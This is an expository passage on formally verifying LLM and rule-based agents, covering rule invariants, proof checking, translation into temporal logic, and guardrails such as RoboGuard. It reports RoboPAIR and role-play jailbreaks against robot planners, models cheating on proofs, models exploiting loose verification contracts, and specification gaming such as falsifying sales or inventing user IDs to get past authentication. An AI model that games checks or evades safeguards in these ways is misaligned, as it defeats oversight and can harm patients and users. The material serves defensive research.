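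The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* finds no model checking of realistic long tasks and reports that existing verified systems handle plans of only about 5 to 30 actions. Soteria appeared after the survey's search but doesn't change these findings much. Its airline plans had a median of only 8 states, and its success rate on the longer Toolathlon tasks was below 20%.

The survey describes AgentProof, which checks diagrams of agent workflows with up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second. Of the 18 workflows it checked, 27% had structural defects and 55% failed a rule requiring human approval. But AgentProof needs the whole diagram in advance, and faster checking doesn't remove that requirement. An agent repairing software decides what to do next after it sees which tests fail, so it has no complete plan to check at the start.

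An agent could instead plan and verify a short stretch, carry it out, observe the result and plan again. If every stretch provably keeps the agent within safe states, the whole run is safe by induction. This requires the agent to observe its state correctly at the start of each stretch, and "safe" must be defined so that the agent can always continue safely from any safe state. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* calls partial verification along these lines promising, but reports finding no demonstration of it at scale.

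## Rules, plans and proofs written by the neural component

The robot discards a plan once it has delivered the antibiotics, so a mistake in the plan affects one delivery. A new rule, however, stays in the agent's program and can interact with every rule already there, so a proof about the old rules doesn't cover the enlarged program. Some hybrid agents now learn rules as they work, and others get them from a language model.

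### Why a new rule can undo a proof

Suppose the hospital wants the robot never to drive with its drawer open. The robot starts out stationary with the drawer shut, and a language model proposes two rules:

1. If a nurse is at the robot, open the drawer.
2. If a delivery is waiting, drive.

A robot with only the first rule never moves, and one with only the second never opens its drawer, so neither can drive with the drawer open. A robot with both rules opens its drawer when a nurse arrives, then drives off with the medicines exposed when a new request comes in.

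Each rule passes its own check, but the two proofs rely on different facts. A proof by induction about a rule set R needs an invariant I, a statement that is true at the start, excludes the bad state, and survives every rule:

for every rule r in R: if I(s) holds and r changes s to s′, then I(s′) holds

The invariant I is "the robot is stationary" for the first rule and "the drawer is shut" for the second. Each rule makes the other's invariant false.

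Adding a rule adds one case to this condition and leaves the old cases unchanged. Engineers can therefore keep most of a proof if the new rule preserves the invariant they already use. Here they could choose the invariant "the robot is stationary or the drawer is shut", let the robot open the drawer only while stationary, and let it drive only with the drawer shut. Both rules then preserve the invariant, so the two rules are safe together.

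The proof assumes that one rule finishes before the robot tests the other's conditions. If both rules fire at the same instant, while the robot is stationary and the drawer is shut, both rules' conditions are met and the robot ends up moving with the drawer open.

### How Soar fires and learns rules

Whether that assumption holds in Soar depends on how the programmer writes the rules. Some rules propose *operators*, Soar's term for possible actions, and others apply the operator that Soar selects. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *NL2GenSym*, give such a pair of rules for filling a jug, and a similar pair, slightly simplified, opens the drawer:

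```
sp {propose*open-drawer
   (state <s> ^nurse present ^motion stopped)
   -->
   (<s> ^operator <o> +)
   (<o> ^name open-drawer)}

sp {apply*open-drawer
   (state <s> ^operator <o> ^drawer shut)
   (<o> ^name open-drawer)
   -->
   (<s> ^drawer open)
   (<s> ^drawer shut -)}
```

The plus sign marks the operator as acceptable, and the minus sign deletes an old fact. Soar applies only one operator per cycle, so the corrected pair of rules is safe if opening and driving are both operators. If a programmer writes them as ordinary rules that fire whenever they match, both can fire together, and the robot may drive with its drawer open.

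Soar itself adds rules by chunking, which Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell described in 1986. Suppose corridors 3 and 5 tie, so Soar creates a subgoal to break the tie. There, the robot works out that corridor 3 is faster when the lift is busy. Soar then traces which facts from the original situation led to this result and writes a new rule with those facts as its conditions: if the lift is busy and both corridors are candidates, prefer corridor 3. The next time those conditions hold, the rule fires immediately, so there is no tie to resolve.

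If a chunk includes every condition the reasoning depended on, it only lets the robot reach the same conclusion faster. But the reasoning may also have depended on something being absent, such as a bed parked in corridor 3. If the chunk omits that condition, the new rule is too general, and the robot will prefer corridor 3 even when a bed blocks it.

That mistake wastes time but doesn't break any safety rule, provided that the safety proof covers every operator the robot could select. Rules that only rank operators can't invalidate such a proof, although they can stop the robot from finishing, for example by always ranking "wait" first. A chunk can also change the state directly, as the rule that opens the drawer does, and engineers then have to check it against the invariant.

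### Language models that write Soar rules

A rule from a language model has no such link to the existing rules, so nothing limits it to conclusions the agent could already have reached. Yuan and colleagues had language models write complete Soar programs for 100 water-jug puzzles. In a typical puzzle, the agent has a 3-litre jug and a 5-litre jug and must measure out exactly 1 litre.

In their system, a language model writes the rules and Soar runs them. A second prompt then asks a model to analyse the run and suggest improvements, and the cycle repeats. The system keeps the best programs as examples for later attempts. A program succeeded if it reached the target within 500,000 decision cycles:

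| Method | Model | All puzzles | Hard puzzles | Average cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules written by hand | – | 84% | 47% | 27,019 |
| Description only | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 0% | – |
| Description only | Qwen-Max | 0% | 0% | – |
| One example program | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 20% | 20,344 |
| One example program | Qwen-Max | 66% | 47% | 20,670 |
| NL2GenSym | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 77% | 14 |
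| NL2GenSym | A Qwen model | 91% | 87% | 16 |

The published total for Qwen-Max with one example is 66%, but the results for the separate puzzle groups add up to 70%. The shortest possible solutions averaged about 8 cycles, so the final programs were close to optimal. The handwritten rules were deliberately basic and mostly tried moves without a strategy.

Yuan and colleagues found that the smaller Gemini Flash beat Gemini Pro, and they conclude that a good architecture can matter more than model size. But only Flash had feedback from running its programs, so the comparison mainly shows that the feedback helped. Removing the second prompt cut the success rate by 23 percentage points.

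The experiments measured only whether a program reached the target and how many cycles it took, and didn't check any safety property. Each round of improvement also produces a different program. One of the best came from the 17th round, so a proof about the first program would have been out of date long before then.

Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models*, studied translation between Soar and ACT-R, another rule-based architecture, which researchers use to simulate human thinking. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 and 4o, both old models by now, to translate a program that counts. The study made six attempts in each direction:

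| Direction | Initial syntax errors | Average rounds of correction | Success after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT-R to Soar | 67% | 2.5 | 100% |
| Soar to ACT-R | 72% | 2.2 | 100% |

Experts corrected the translations, so the 100% doesn't measure what the models could do alone. The study doesn't give separate results for the two models. The numbers are also hard to interpret, because 72% can't be a share of six attempts and an average of 2.5 rounds is inconsistent with complete success after two.

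The experts checked that each translation ran, kept the logic of the task and counted correctly, but they did not check a safety property. A proof about the Soar program would not automatically apply to its translation, because ACT-R has no built-in equivalent of Soar's subgoals, and the translator has to write extra rules to replace them.

### Agents that change their own programs

Other agents add rules while they work. In Shahid and Rothe's *AGEL-Comp* (2026), an agent in a simulated game walks towards a coin beside a fire and unexpectedly loses health. It searches its memory for an occasion when the same action went as expected. If exactly one fact differs between the two situations, here the fire, the agent treats that fact as the cause. A logic program then generalises the observation into a rule such as "anything harmful causes damage", and the agent uses the rule in later plans.

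This is a sensible way to learn from a few examples, but the agent can pick the wrong fact as the cause if the real cause was something it didn't perceive. Shahid and Rothe describe a "neural theorem prover" that checks plans against the rules and, they write, provides a provable guarantee. That claim is too strong, because the prover matches symbols by how similar their learned representations are and returns a score, and a high score isn't a logical proof. The agent also retrains the prover on its new rules, so the checker changes along with the program it checks. The learning cycle they describe has no step that verifies the enlarged rule set.

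For BDI agents, *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* proposed such a step in 2020. The agent keeps a description of each action's preconditions and expected effects. If a Mars rover repeatedly fails to reach a waypoint by its usual route, for example, it marks that action as unreliable and looks for a replacement among its other actions. If it finds none, it learns a new description from experience. An automated planner repairs the plans that used the old action, and the model checker AJPF verifies the repaired plans before the rover acts on them.

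The proposal had no implementation, and checking could take too long in practice. AJPF needed around 12 hours to check the vehicle-platooning agent, and a robot in a hospital corridor can't wait that long to repair a plan. The paper suggests that the agent might not need a complete new check if the replacement has the same effects as the old action, but leaves the exact conditions to future work. For safety, the replacement also has to preserve the invariant throughout, since a new route might lead to the same ward but pass an open staircase.

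Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, surveyed 98 papers on machine learning in BDI agents, of which 81 dealt with representing beliefs, planning or both. Only seven addressed how to revise conflicting beliefs, and none used learning to generate the options from which an agent chooses its intentions. Agiollo and Omicini attribute this gap to the need for formal checks in those two steps, which black-box models make difficult.

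Half of the papers used language models, and many of the agents in them store their beliefs and reasoning as text, which is hard to verify. A plan such as "take the antibiotics up when the corridor looks quiet" has no trigger or guard that a model checker could examine. Someone has to translate the plan into a formal language first, and the proof then covers only the translation.

### A proof with every program

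A more general remedy is to require the language model to supply a machine-checked proof with everything it writes. The idea goes back to proof-carrying code in the 1990s, in which a program from an untrusted source arrives with a proof that it is safe to run. For a new robot rule, the process would be:

1. The language model writes the rule and a proof that the enlarged rule set still meets the specification.
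2. A small checker goes through the proof step by step.
3. If every step is valid, the robot installs the rule. Otherwise, it keeps its old program.

The checker is sound if, for every program and every proof,

check(program, specification, proof) = yes ⇒ the program meets the specification

The guarantee doesn't depend on how anyone found the proof, so it transfers for the same reason as an unconstrained-output proof, even if a model trying to deceive the hospital wrote it. A better model may find proofs for more programs, but it can't make the checker accept a false proof unless the checker has a bug. A capable model might be good at finding such bugs, which is a strong reason to keep the checker small.

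### Proving that a program solves every problem

*Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (Stein, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to *generalised plans*, which are programs that take any problem in a domain and return a plan for it. Soteria, by contrast, proves properties of one plan for one request.

In Spanner, one of the domains, a man walks along a one-way path from a shed to a gate. He passes spanners on the way and has to tighten loose nuts at the gate. Each spanner can tighten only one nut, and he can't go back for a spanner he missed. The program should therefore have him pick up every spanner he passes and use a different one for each nut.

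Testing the program on 100 examples wouldn't show that it works with a longer path or more nuts. Stein and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.6-Sol write the program in Lean, together with a proof of this theorem:

for every starting state s and goal g: if (s, g) is a valid problem, then the robot can carry out solve(s, g) step by step, and the final state satisfies g

An ordinary program first translates the domain's PDDL description into Lean. The language model then writes "solve" and tests it on six small problems before attempting the proof. If Lean rejects the proof, the model gets the error message and tries again. For six domains, the model replied that a complete proof was too complex to write at once, so Stein and colleagues let it write an outline first and prove the parts separately.

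| Domain | How the model wrote the proof | Exchanges for the proof | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | All at once | 3 | 9 min |
| Ferry | All at once | 3 | 12 min |
| Hiking | All at once | 2 | 12 min |
| Delivery | All at once | 3 | 13 min |
| Grippers | All at once | 3 | 13 min |
| Logistics | All at once | 3 | 20 min |
| Satellite | All at once | 4 | 27 min |
| Miconic | In parts | 11 | 25 min |
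| Blocksworld | In parts | 24 | 30 min |
| Goldminer | In parts | 36 | 47 min |
| Spanner | In parts | 36 | 49 min |
| Rovers | In parts | 45 | 54 min |
| Transport | In parts | No proof | – |

Earlier automatic methods had handled only simple cases, such as clearing a single block or delivering packages with one vehicle. Twelve domains out of thirteen is a big improvement, but people still defined which problems count as valid, supplied facts that stay true throughout a plan, and gave the model strategies from an earlier study, corrected where necessary.

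The theorem also guarantees that the plan reaches the goal, which an unconstrained-output proof can't do. This is possible because the language model has no part in running the finished program. A hospital that used such a program for deliveries could replace the language model without affecting the program or its proof. The guarantee assumes that every action has its expected effect, so it wouldn't cover a drawer that jams.

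Stein and colleagues also had to guard against cheating. A language model can make the theorem easier, for example by redefining a symbol. It can also add an unproved assumption or exploit a weakness in the software around Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each proof. Their system therefore bans custom notation, compares the final theorem with the original, lists the assumptions, and rechecks everything from scratch with a separate checker. A hospital would need similar precautions, because even a sound kernel can be given the wrong theorem to check.

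### Do impossibility results rule this out?

The Transport program solved every problem in the two test sets Stein and colleagues tried, but a robot that requires proofs would have to reject it. Two papers from 2026 argue that some safe programs will always lack a proof.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper that decides whether to run programs written by an AI assistant. The argument makes three main assumptions. The programs can perform any computation and have no time limit. The rules, such as "never open the safe", concern only visible behaviour. The gatekeeper may permit a program only on finite evidence that a machine can check.

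The proof uses Turing's result that no procedure can determine for every program whether it eventually stops (the halting problem). For any computation, one can write a program that runs it and opens the safe if it finishes. This program is safe exactly when the computation runs forever. If every safe program had checkable evidence of its safety, a computer could search for that evidence and so confirm every case in which a computation never stops, but Turing's result rules this out.

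One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that searches for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. To certify this program, the gatekeeper would need a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, which states that no such number exists.

He also shows how to construct a safe program that a given sound checker must reject. The program searches for evidence of its own safety that the checker would accept, and opens the safe if it finds any. If such evidence existed, the program would be unsafe and the checker would be wrong to accept it. A sound checker therefore accepts no such evidence, so the program searches forever and never opens the safe. The program is only slightly longer than the checker.

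A time limit makes the question decidable, because the gatekeeper can run each program until the limit. But Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that always answers correctly needs roughly the full time limit on some programs.

These theorems are correct, but they don't threaten soundness. Every program that a sound checker accepts is still safe. What they exclude is a checker that also accepts every safe program, and the hospital doesn't need one. Pérez-Acle makes this point himself with the condition

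O ⊆ A ⊆ P

where P contains all the safe programs, A the ones the gatekeeper accepts, and O the ones it is obliged to accept. If O contains only a few simple delivery programs, a checker can easily satisfy this condition. The language model can also rewrite a rejected program in a form that is easier to prove.

His experiments suggest that difficult cases are rare unless someone constructs them. He examined all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions for a very simple computer. For 98.2% of them, sound methods settled whether the program was safe, and they made no mistakes. Language models write much longer programs, so the percentage for those could be quite different.

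Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, makes a different argument about single decisions. Let x encode a situation, the system's output and the policy, and let P(x) mean that the output complies. K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x, is the length of the shortest program that prints x. Hasan proves that, for any sound formal system and all sufficiently large n, the system can't prove any statement of the form

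P(x) and K(x) > n

If it could, a short program could search through all proofs, find the first one of this form and print its x. That program would be much shorter than n, which contradicts K(x) > n.

Hasan concludes from this that no verifier can certify all compliant cases above a certain complexity, but that doesn't follow. The theorem concerns proofs that x complies *and* is complex, while a verifier only has to prove that x complies. Suppose the policy limits the robot's speed command to 1 m/s. A checker can certify every compliant case by comparing the command with that limit, however complex the camera image in x is.

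Hasan's recommendation to attach a proof to each decision is good advice, but the theorem doesn't support it. Under his definitions, certifying a case means that a proof of P(x) exists, so if complex cases had no such proof, there would be nothing to attach.

### Cheaper proofs and the Safeguarded AI programme

The more practical obstacle has been the labor that proofs require, which may have been about twenty person-years for the seL4 kernel. In Stein and colleagues' experiments, writing and proving a program took less than an hour in each of the twelve domains where GPT-5.6-Sol found a proof.

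Those programs are much smaller than a kernel, and people had specified the domains and the valid problems in advance. Stein and colleagues also tested only one model, so their results can't show how quickly proof times fall as models improve.

The expectation that proofs would become easier to produce has already changed a major research programme. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started Safeguarded AI in 2024 to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings with mathematical guarantees. ARIA planned to fund a team to develop specialised machine-learning systems for this purpose, but cancelled the selection shortly before applications were due to close.

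ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with the programme's then director, David Dalrymple, gives the reason for the pivot. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected. He thought many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would soon arrive anyway, so he preferred to build better tools for those models to use. He also argued that a trusted proof checker gives an AI system feedback that is harder to game than ordinary software tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

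In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, Ammann reports that ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for machine learning into tools that include languages for describing systems that mix software, physics and neural networks, and databases that accept a new statement only with a valid proof. The plan changed partly because of faster AI progress. The programme had also hoped for international agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified gatekeepers, and Ammann now considers timely agreement less likely.

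She also expects that, as AI systems do more of the proving, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. In the Spanner proof, for example, Lean has checked the 46 definitions and lemmas that the language model wrote, so nobody has to read them. A person still has to read the definition of a valid problem, which requires at least as many spanners as nuts and a path without loops. If a real site has fewer spanners than nuts, the proof is still correct but does not cover what the program will do there.

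## From instructions to formal rules

Gates, plan verifiers and proof checkers can only apply the rules they receive. Hospitals write their rules in English, and turning them into formulas used to take a specialist. Language models now do much of this translation, so a neural component that engineers kept out of the trusted base can re-enter it by producing the formulas. This matters more if, as Ammann expects, trust comes to depend mainly on specifications.

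### One instruction in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a common language for such rules. An LTL formula describes how facts may change from one step of a run to the next, using these operators:

| Formula | True at a given step if |
|---|---|
| !p | p is false |
| p & q | p and q are both true |
| p → q | p is false or q is true |
| X p | p is true at the next step |
| G p | p is true now and at every later step |
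| F p | p is true now or at some later step |
| p U q | q is true now or later, and p is true at every step before that |

Suppose the hospital's manual says, "If the fire alarm sounds, the robot must stay out of the lifts until the all-clear." Let "alarm" mean that the bell is ringing, "lift" that the robot enters a lift, and "clear" that someone gives the all-clear. One translation is

G(alarm → (!lift U clear))

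A shorter one is

G(alarm → !lift)

The shorter formula looks reasonable if "alarm" stands for the whole emergency. But here it stands for the bell, and people often silence a bell before an emergency is over:

| Step | Bell | All-clear | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ringing | Not given | Waits |
| 2 | Silent | Not given | Enters a lift |
| 3 | Silent | Given | Leaves the lift |

This run violates the longer formula at step 2, because the robot enters the lift before the all-clear. The run satisfies the shorter formula, which restricts the robot only while the bell rings. A gate that enforces the shorter formula perfectly would therefore let the robot into a lift during a fire.

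The longer formula also has a defect, because the operator U requires the all-clear to come eventually. This is a liveness property, and no gate can make a fire officer give the all-clear. The usual remedy is to replace U with the "weak until" operator W, which also accepts runs in which the robot stays out of the lifts forever. The rule is then a safety property that a gate can enforce.

### Three kinds of fault

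The shorter formula is a *wrong translation*, because the sentence in the manual was clear enough and the formula has a different meaning.

A rule can also be missing. If the manual never mentions the MRI scanner, whose magnet pulls in steel objects, no formula will keep a steel robot out of the scanner room.

The rule can also be *too weak* to express what its author wanted. Suppose the manual requires someone to press "received" before the robot leaves a delivery. Even if a programmer translates this perfectly, a passing visitor can still press the button and take the antibiotics.

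Comparing the formula with the manual can reveal a wrong translation but not the other two faults, because the manual has no sentence about the scanner, and the sentence about the button agrees with its formula.

### How often models translate correctly

Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six language models 15 requirements from real software documents. Each model translated each requirement five times, and the researchers judged the formulas by hand. They conclude that general-purpose models are becoming useful assistants for this work, even without special training. A person still has to check the formulas, because reversing an implication changes the rule. For example, "the drawer opens only if a nurse is present" should become G(open → nurse). The reverse, G(nurse → open), makes the robot open its drawer whenever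 a nurse walks past and lets it open the drawer when only visitors are there.

*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) used a much larger set of 5,900 sentence-formula pairs. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tested older models on requirements that came with a list of permitted propositions.

| Test | Model | Correct translations |
|---|---|---|
| *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control*, first of two settings | Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.7% |
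| | GPT-5.5 | 62.8% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 59.0% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL*, with five examples | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15.4% |
| | GPT-4o | 14.7% |

GPT-5.5 did slightly better than GPT-5.4, but scores from different tests are hard to compare, partly because the tests have different criteria for a correct formula. Newcomb and Ochoa accepted any formula that captured the requirement, since an ambiguous sentence can have several good translations. In the test with 5,900 pairs, only formulas logically equivalent to a single reference counted as correct, so some reasonable translations may have been marked wrong.

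The difficulty of the sentences matters even more. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), a system built on GPT-4o matched the reference formula about 95% of the time on three academic benchmarks with short, regular formulas. The system splits up each sentence before translating it, but some earlier methods also reached about 90% on the same benchmarks. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, GPT-4o alone often wrote well-formed formulas about propositions that weren't on the list.

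A parser catches few of these mistakes. When GPT-4o was given examples to follow in *NeuroNL2LTL*, 78.2% of its formulas had valid syntax, but fewer than 16% were correct. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found no study with a semantic error rate below 10% for open-ended tasks, and no method that proves a translation is faithful to the original sentence.

### Rules written while the robot works

A rule such as "harm nobody" doesn't name any rooms, because its author can't know where people will be. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, therefore let a language model write new formulas as the robot discovers its surroundings. Their system, RoboGuard, works like this:

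1. Designers supply a list of the robot's actions and a few rules in English. In the main experiments the rules were to respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid hazardous areas.
2. The robot builds a map of regions and objects. A "root-of-trust" language model applies each rule to the map and writes formulas such as G(!goto(region_1)). It never sees the user's request, so a malicious user can't persuade it directly.
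3. An ordinary program combines the formulas, turns them into an automaton and runs the planner's proposed actions through it. If the automaton accepts the plan, the robot follows it. Otherwise, the program returns control based on the safety formulas alone.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the result always satisfies the formulas, whatever the planner proposes. The hospital could therefore replace the planner and the theorem would still hold. They add that actual safety depends on whether the formulas match what the designers consider safe.

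GPT-4o served as both the planner and the root-of-trust model in the experiments. The researchers used 70 harmful requests, such as blocking an emergency exit or driving into someone, in three types of simulated environment. The strongest attack was RoboPAIR, a program that rewrites a harmful request until the planner complies. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

| Attack | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
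|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request presented as a film scene | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR with access to RoboGuard's internal state | – | 5.2% |

On a real wheeled robot, a Clearpath Jackal, RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful requests when RoboGuard was off and with none when it was on. The robot completed every safe task in both conditions. RoboGuard's failure rate could still be several percent, because 35 attempts are too few to rule that out. The simulated scenes also included harder cases than the real ones.

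Since the enforcement is provably correct, Ravichandran and colleagues trace the remaining failures to the formulas. In some tests, the model had to identify a hammer as a possible weapon as well as a tool, and if it didn't, the rule about the hammer was missing. The quality of the formulas also depended heavily on whether the model reasoned step by step before writing them. In the office-building tests, 4.3% of RoboPAIR attacks succeeded when it did, and 12.8% when it wrote formulas immediately. More random sampling made no difference when the model reasoned first, but raised the rate to 25.7% when it didn't.

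RoboGuard's instructions to its root-of-trust model also contain a good example of a weak rule. For a ban on obstructing region a, they suggest

G(goto(a) → F(!goto(a)))

The propositions are the robot's actions, so this formula only requires the robot to do something other than "go to a" at some later step. A robot that drives to the emergency exit, stays there and answers a question satisfies it. The formula G(!goto(exit)) would stop the robot from blocking the exit, but it would also ban harmless visits.

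Nobody can review these formulas in advance, because the model writes them during operation. If the hospital upgrades the root-of-trust model, the theorem remains true, but the engineers have to repeat the attack tests.

*LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) gives the language model less responsibility. Experts write the safety rules, and the model uses past runs to add rules that make the agent more efficient. In Minecraft, one learned rule stops the agent from making a wooden pickaxe when it already has one. On 100 simulated household tasks, the method raised completion rates by 25% over the same planner without it. The program deletes a rule if the agent runs into it too often. This makes sense for a rule about pickaxes, but a safety rule should never work this way, because a planner could remove it by repeatedly trying to break it.

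### Rules written from a policy document

When the policy already exists as a document, a model can translate it into formal rules before the agent starts work, and people have time to check the result. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, do this with Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for rules about who may do what. Gemini 3 Pro writes the Cedar rules from the agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and the policy document. Cedar's tools then look for syntax errors, undefined names, contradictions and rules that have no effect. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checks whether the rules match the original text.

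Mondl and colleagues tested the pipeline on MedAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that work with medical records. Other researchers had written an 88-rule policy in English for it and programmed 23 of the rules by hand. By their own count, these handwritten rules had let no violations through. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs through their generated policy, along with some rules that Claude Opus 4.7 had transcribed from the earlier researchers' code. Even when the agents had worked under the 23 handwritten rules, the new policy blocked 167 of 300 ordinary runs and 42 of 49 adversarial ones.

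Mondl and colleagues interpret this as broader coverage of the 88 rules, which is plausible, but the policy may also block far too much. Across the three versions of the ordinary tasks, 259 runs contained an attempt to change a record, and the policy blocked 253 of them. A gate that refused every change would have scored slightly higher. The study measured coverage, not whether an agent could still finish its work. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before a change. Because the runs were recorded, the agent couldn't comply after a refusal, as a live one might.

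Cedar also evaluates each request without any memory of earlier ones, so it can't express "until the all-clear" unless another program tracks the alarm and passes the result to Cedar. Mondl and colleagues leave rules about order to future work.

Agent-C's rule language does express the order of actions. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the rules for the online shop from its policy text, then used them to control the small model Qwen3-8B on ordinary retail tasks. The agent conformed to the policy in every run and completed 42.11% of the tasks, the same as with the handwritten rules. The generated rules contained some extra checks, but the equal completion rate suggests that these didn't hinder the agent.

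The perfect conformance is weaker evidence, because if Kamath and colleagues scored it against the generated rules, a missing rule wouldn't have lowered the score. This experiment also didn't include the adversarial tasks, and ordinary customers rarely look for gaps in a policy.

### Training against weak contracts

A weak rule may cause no trouble for years if nobody has a reason to exploit it, but training can give a model that reason. In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) used Dafny's verifier to train the small language model Qwen2.5-7B to write programs. Each task had a description in English and a formal contract. The model earned the full reward if Dafny proved that its program met the contract, and a tenth of it if the program only compiled. It earned nothing if it changed the contract or disabled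 the verification.

The average reward on tasks outside the training set rose from 2.2% of the maximum to 58.1%. Dafny had checked the proofs correctly, but Tan read some of the programs and found that they didn't do what the English descriptions specified.

Some of the contracts were so loose that a trivial program could satisfy them. One required only that the answer not be negative, so the model wrote a program that always returned zero. Others contained a helper function that already computed the answer, and the model's program just called it. Such a helper ruins a training exercise, but a user would still get the right answer. The loose contracts are more dangerous, because a wrong program can pass with a valid proof.

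Tan examined only five tasks at each stage of training, too few to show how much of the 58.1% came from exploiting contracts. He then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger set of 2,334 tasks and kept the 1,149 whose contracts were reasonably faithful and neither too revealing nor too easy. In a new training run on these tasks, the share of verified programs peaked at 24.7% and ended at 9.7%. Some of the drop from 58.1% must come from removing easy tasks. Training with up to four attempts per task, and Dafny's error messages between attempts, later raised the share from 9.7% to 31.1%.

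Even without training, an agent can find gaps in its rules by retrying. Soteria's planner, for example, can revise a rejected plan several times. If plans that satisfy only the letter of the rules are easier to find than plans that respect their purpose, retrying until the verifier accepts a plan will tend to produce one that satisfies only the letter.

### Do stronger models exploit weak rules less?

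*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) provides some grounds for optimism. It tests coding agents on 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for the JSON data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see a written specification and tests that each checked one feature. Hidden tests combined the same features. In the database task, the visible tests checked joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test did both in one query. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates measures how far visible success overstates real success.

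Almost every model passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap was smaller for models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but even the strongest models had one. Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size, although the relationship was loose.

In the most extreme case, an agent asked to write a compiler produced a 2,900-line table of memorised outputs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program had earlier found a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but it selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agent had written each feature separately and the features didn't work together.

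*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) provides evidence for the opposite. Specification gaming means scoring well through an action that the designers didn't intend, and each of the paper's eight test settings makes this possible. In one, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, the agent has to summarise an article whose file is empty, and an invented summary passes because only the answer's format is checked.

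All four models compared before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning gamed the specification more often afterward, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. Giving a model more time to reason also raised the rate slightly, though results were mixed between settings.

These findings conflict less than they seem to because the studies measure different things. Every task in SpecBench has an honest solution that passes all the tests, and a more capable model is more likely to find it. A model that doesn't cheat but fails to make the features work together gets the same gap as one that cheats, so the gap partly measures competence. In several of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' settings, there is no honest way to get a high score, so being better at the task doesn't help. Their comparison also does more to isolate the effect of training, since the two models in a pair share an origin,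 while SpecBench compares models from different companies. However, some of the untrained models were too weak to reach the point where they could cheat, so part of the increase may reflect ability.

A better model could therefore make fewer accidental mistakes and still be more likely to exploit a rule that obstructs its task. The second tendency is more worrying for an agent behind a gate, because the gate creates a conflict between rule and task whenever it blocks the easiest way to finish.

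### From coding tests to safety rules

The memorised compiler would fail a formal contract that required correct output for every program, so formal rules eliminate the crudest exploits. They don't help with anything the contract leaves out, as Tan's results show.

Safety rules also play a different role from tests. A coding agent's purpose is to pass its tests, but a delivery robot gets no credit for staying out of the lifts, so it has little reason to look for loopholes in that rule unless the rule prevents a delivery. Suppose instead that a gate allows ten doses per patient per day and a nurse asks for an eleventh. A model could complete the request by recording the dose under another patient's number, which would keep each patient's count within the limit. Models on τ-Bench have done something similar, inventing user identifiers to get past authentication checks.

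Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that gaming rose after reasoning training by an average of 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, which suggests that coding tests overstate the effect on other kinds of work. They suspect that the difference comes from training on coding problems, and that gaming elsewhere may increase as companies train models on a wider range of tasks. Neither study tested formal rules on tool calls, so it is unknown how large the effect is when a gate enforces such rules.

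Telling a model not to use a particular exploit reduced gaming in most models but didn't eliminate it. Designers also have to know about the exploit to forbid it, in which case they could usually fix the rule instead.

### Finding the faults

Comparing several translations of the same text into logic can reveal mistakes. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* describes an Amazon service that checks chatbots' answers against company policies. A language model first translates the policy into logic. Three models then translate each answer independently, and a solver compares the results. The service approves an answer only if all three translations agree and the policy implies the answer.

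Using three models reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10 in 1,689 test decisions, but it also lowered recall, the share of valid answers that the service approved, from 28.0% to 14.9%. An and colleagues report this as an increase in "soundness", the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, from 98.4% to 99.4%. A service that approves nothing would score 100% on that measure. Someone relying on an approval would care more that 10 of the 179 approved answers, or about one in eighteen, were wrong.

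Cross-checking also fails when the models all misinterpret an instruction in the same way. If all three interpret "alarm" as the bell, they will produce the same wrong formula for the lifts.

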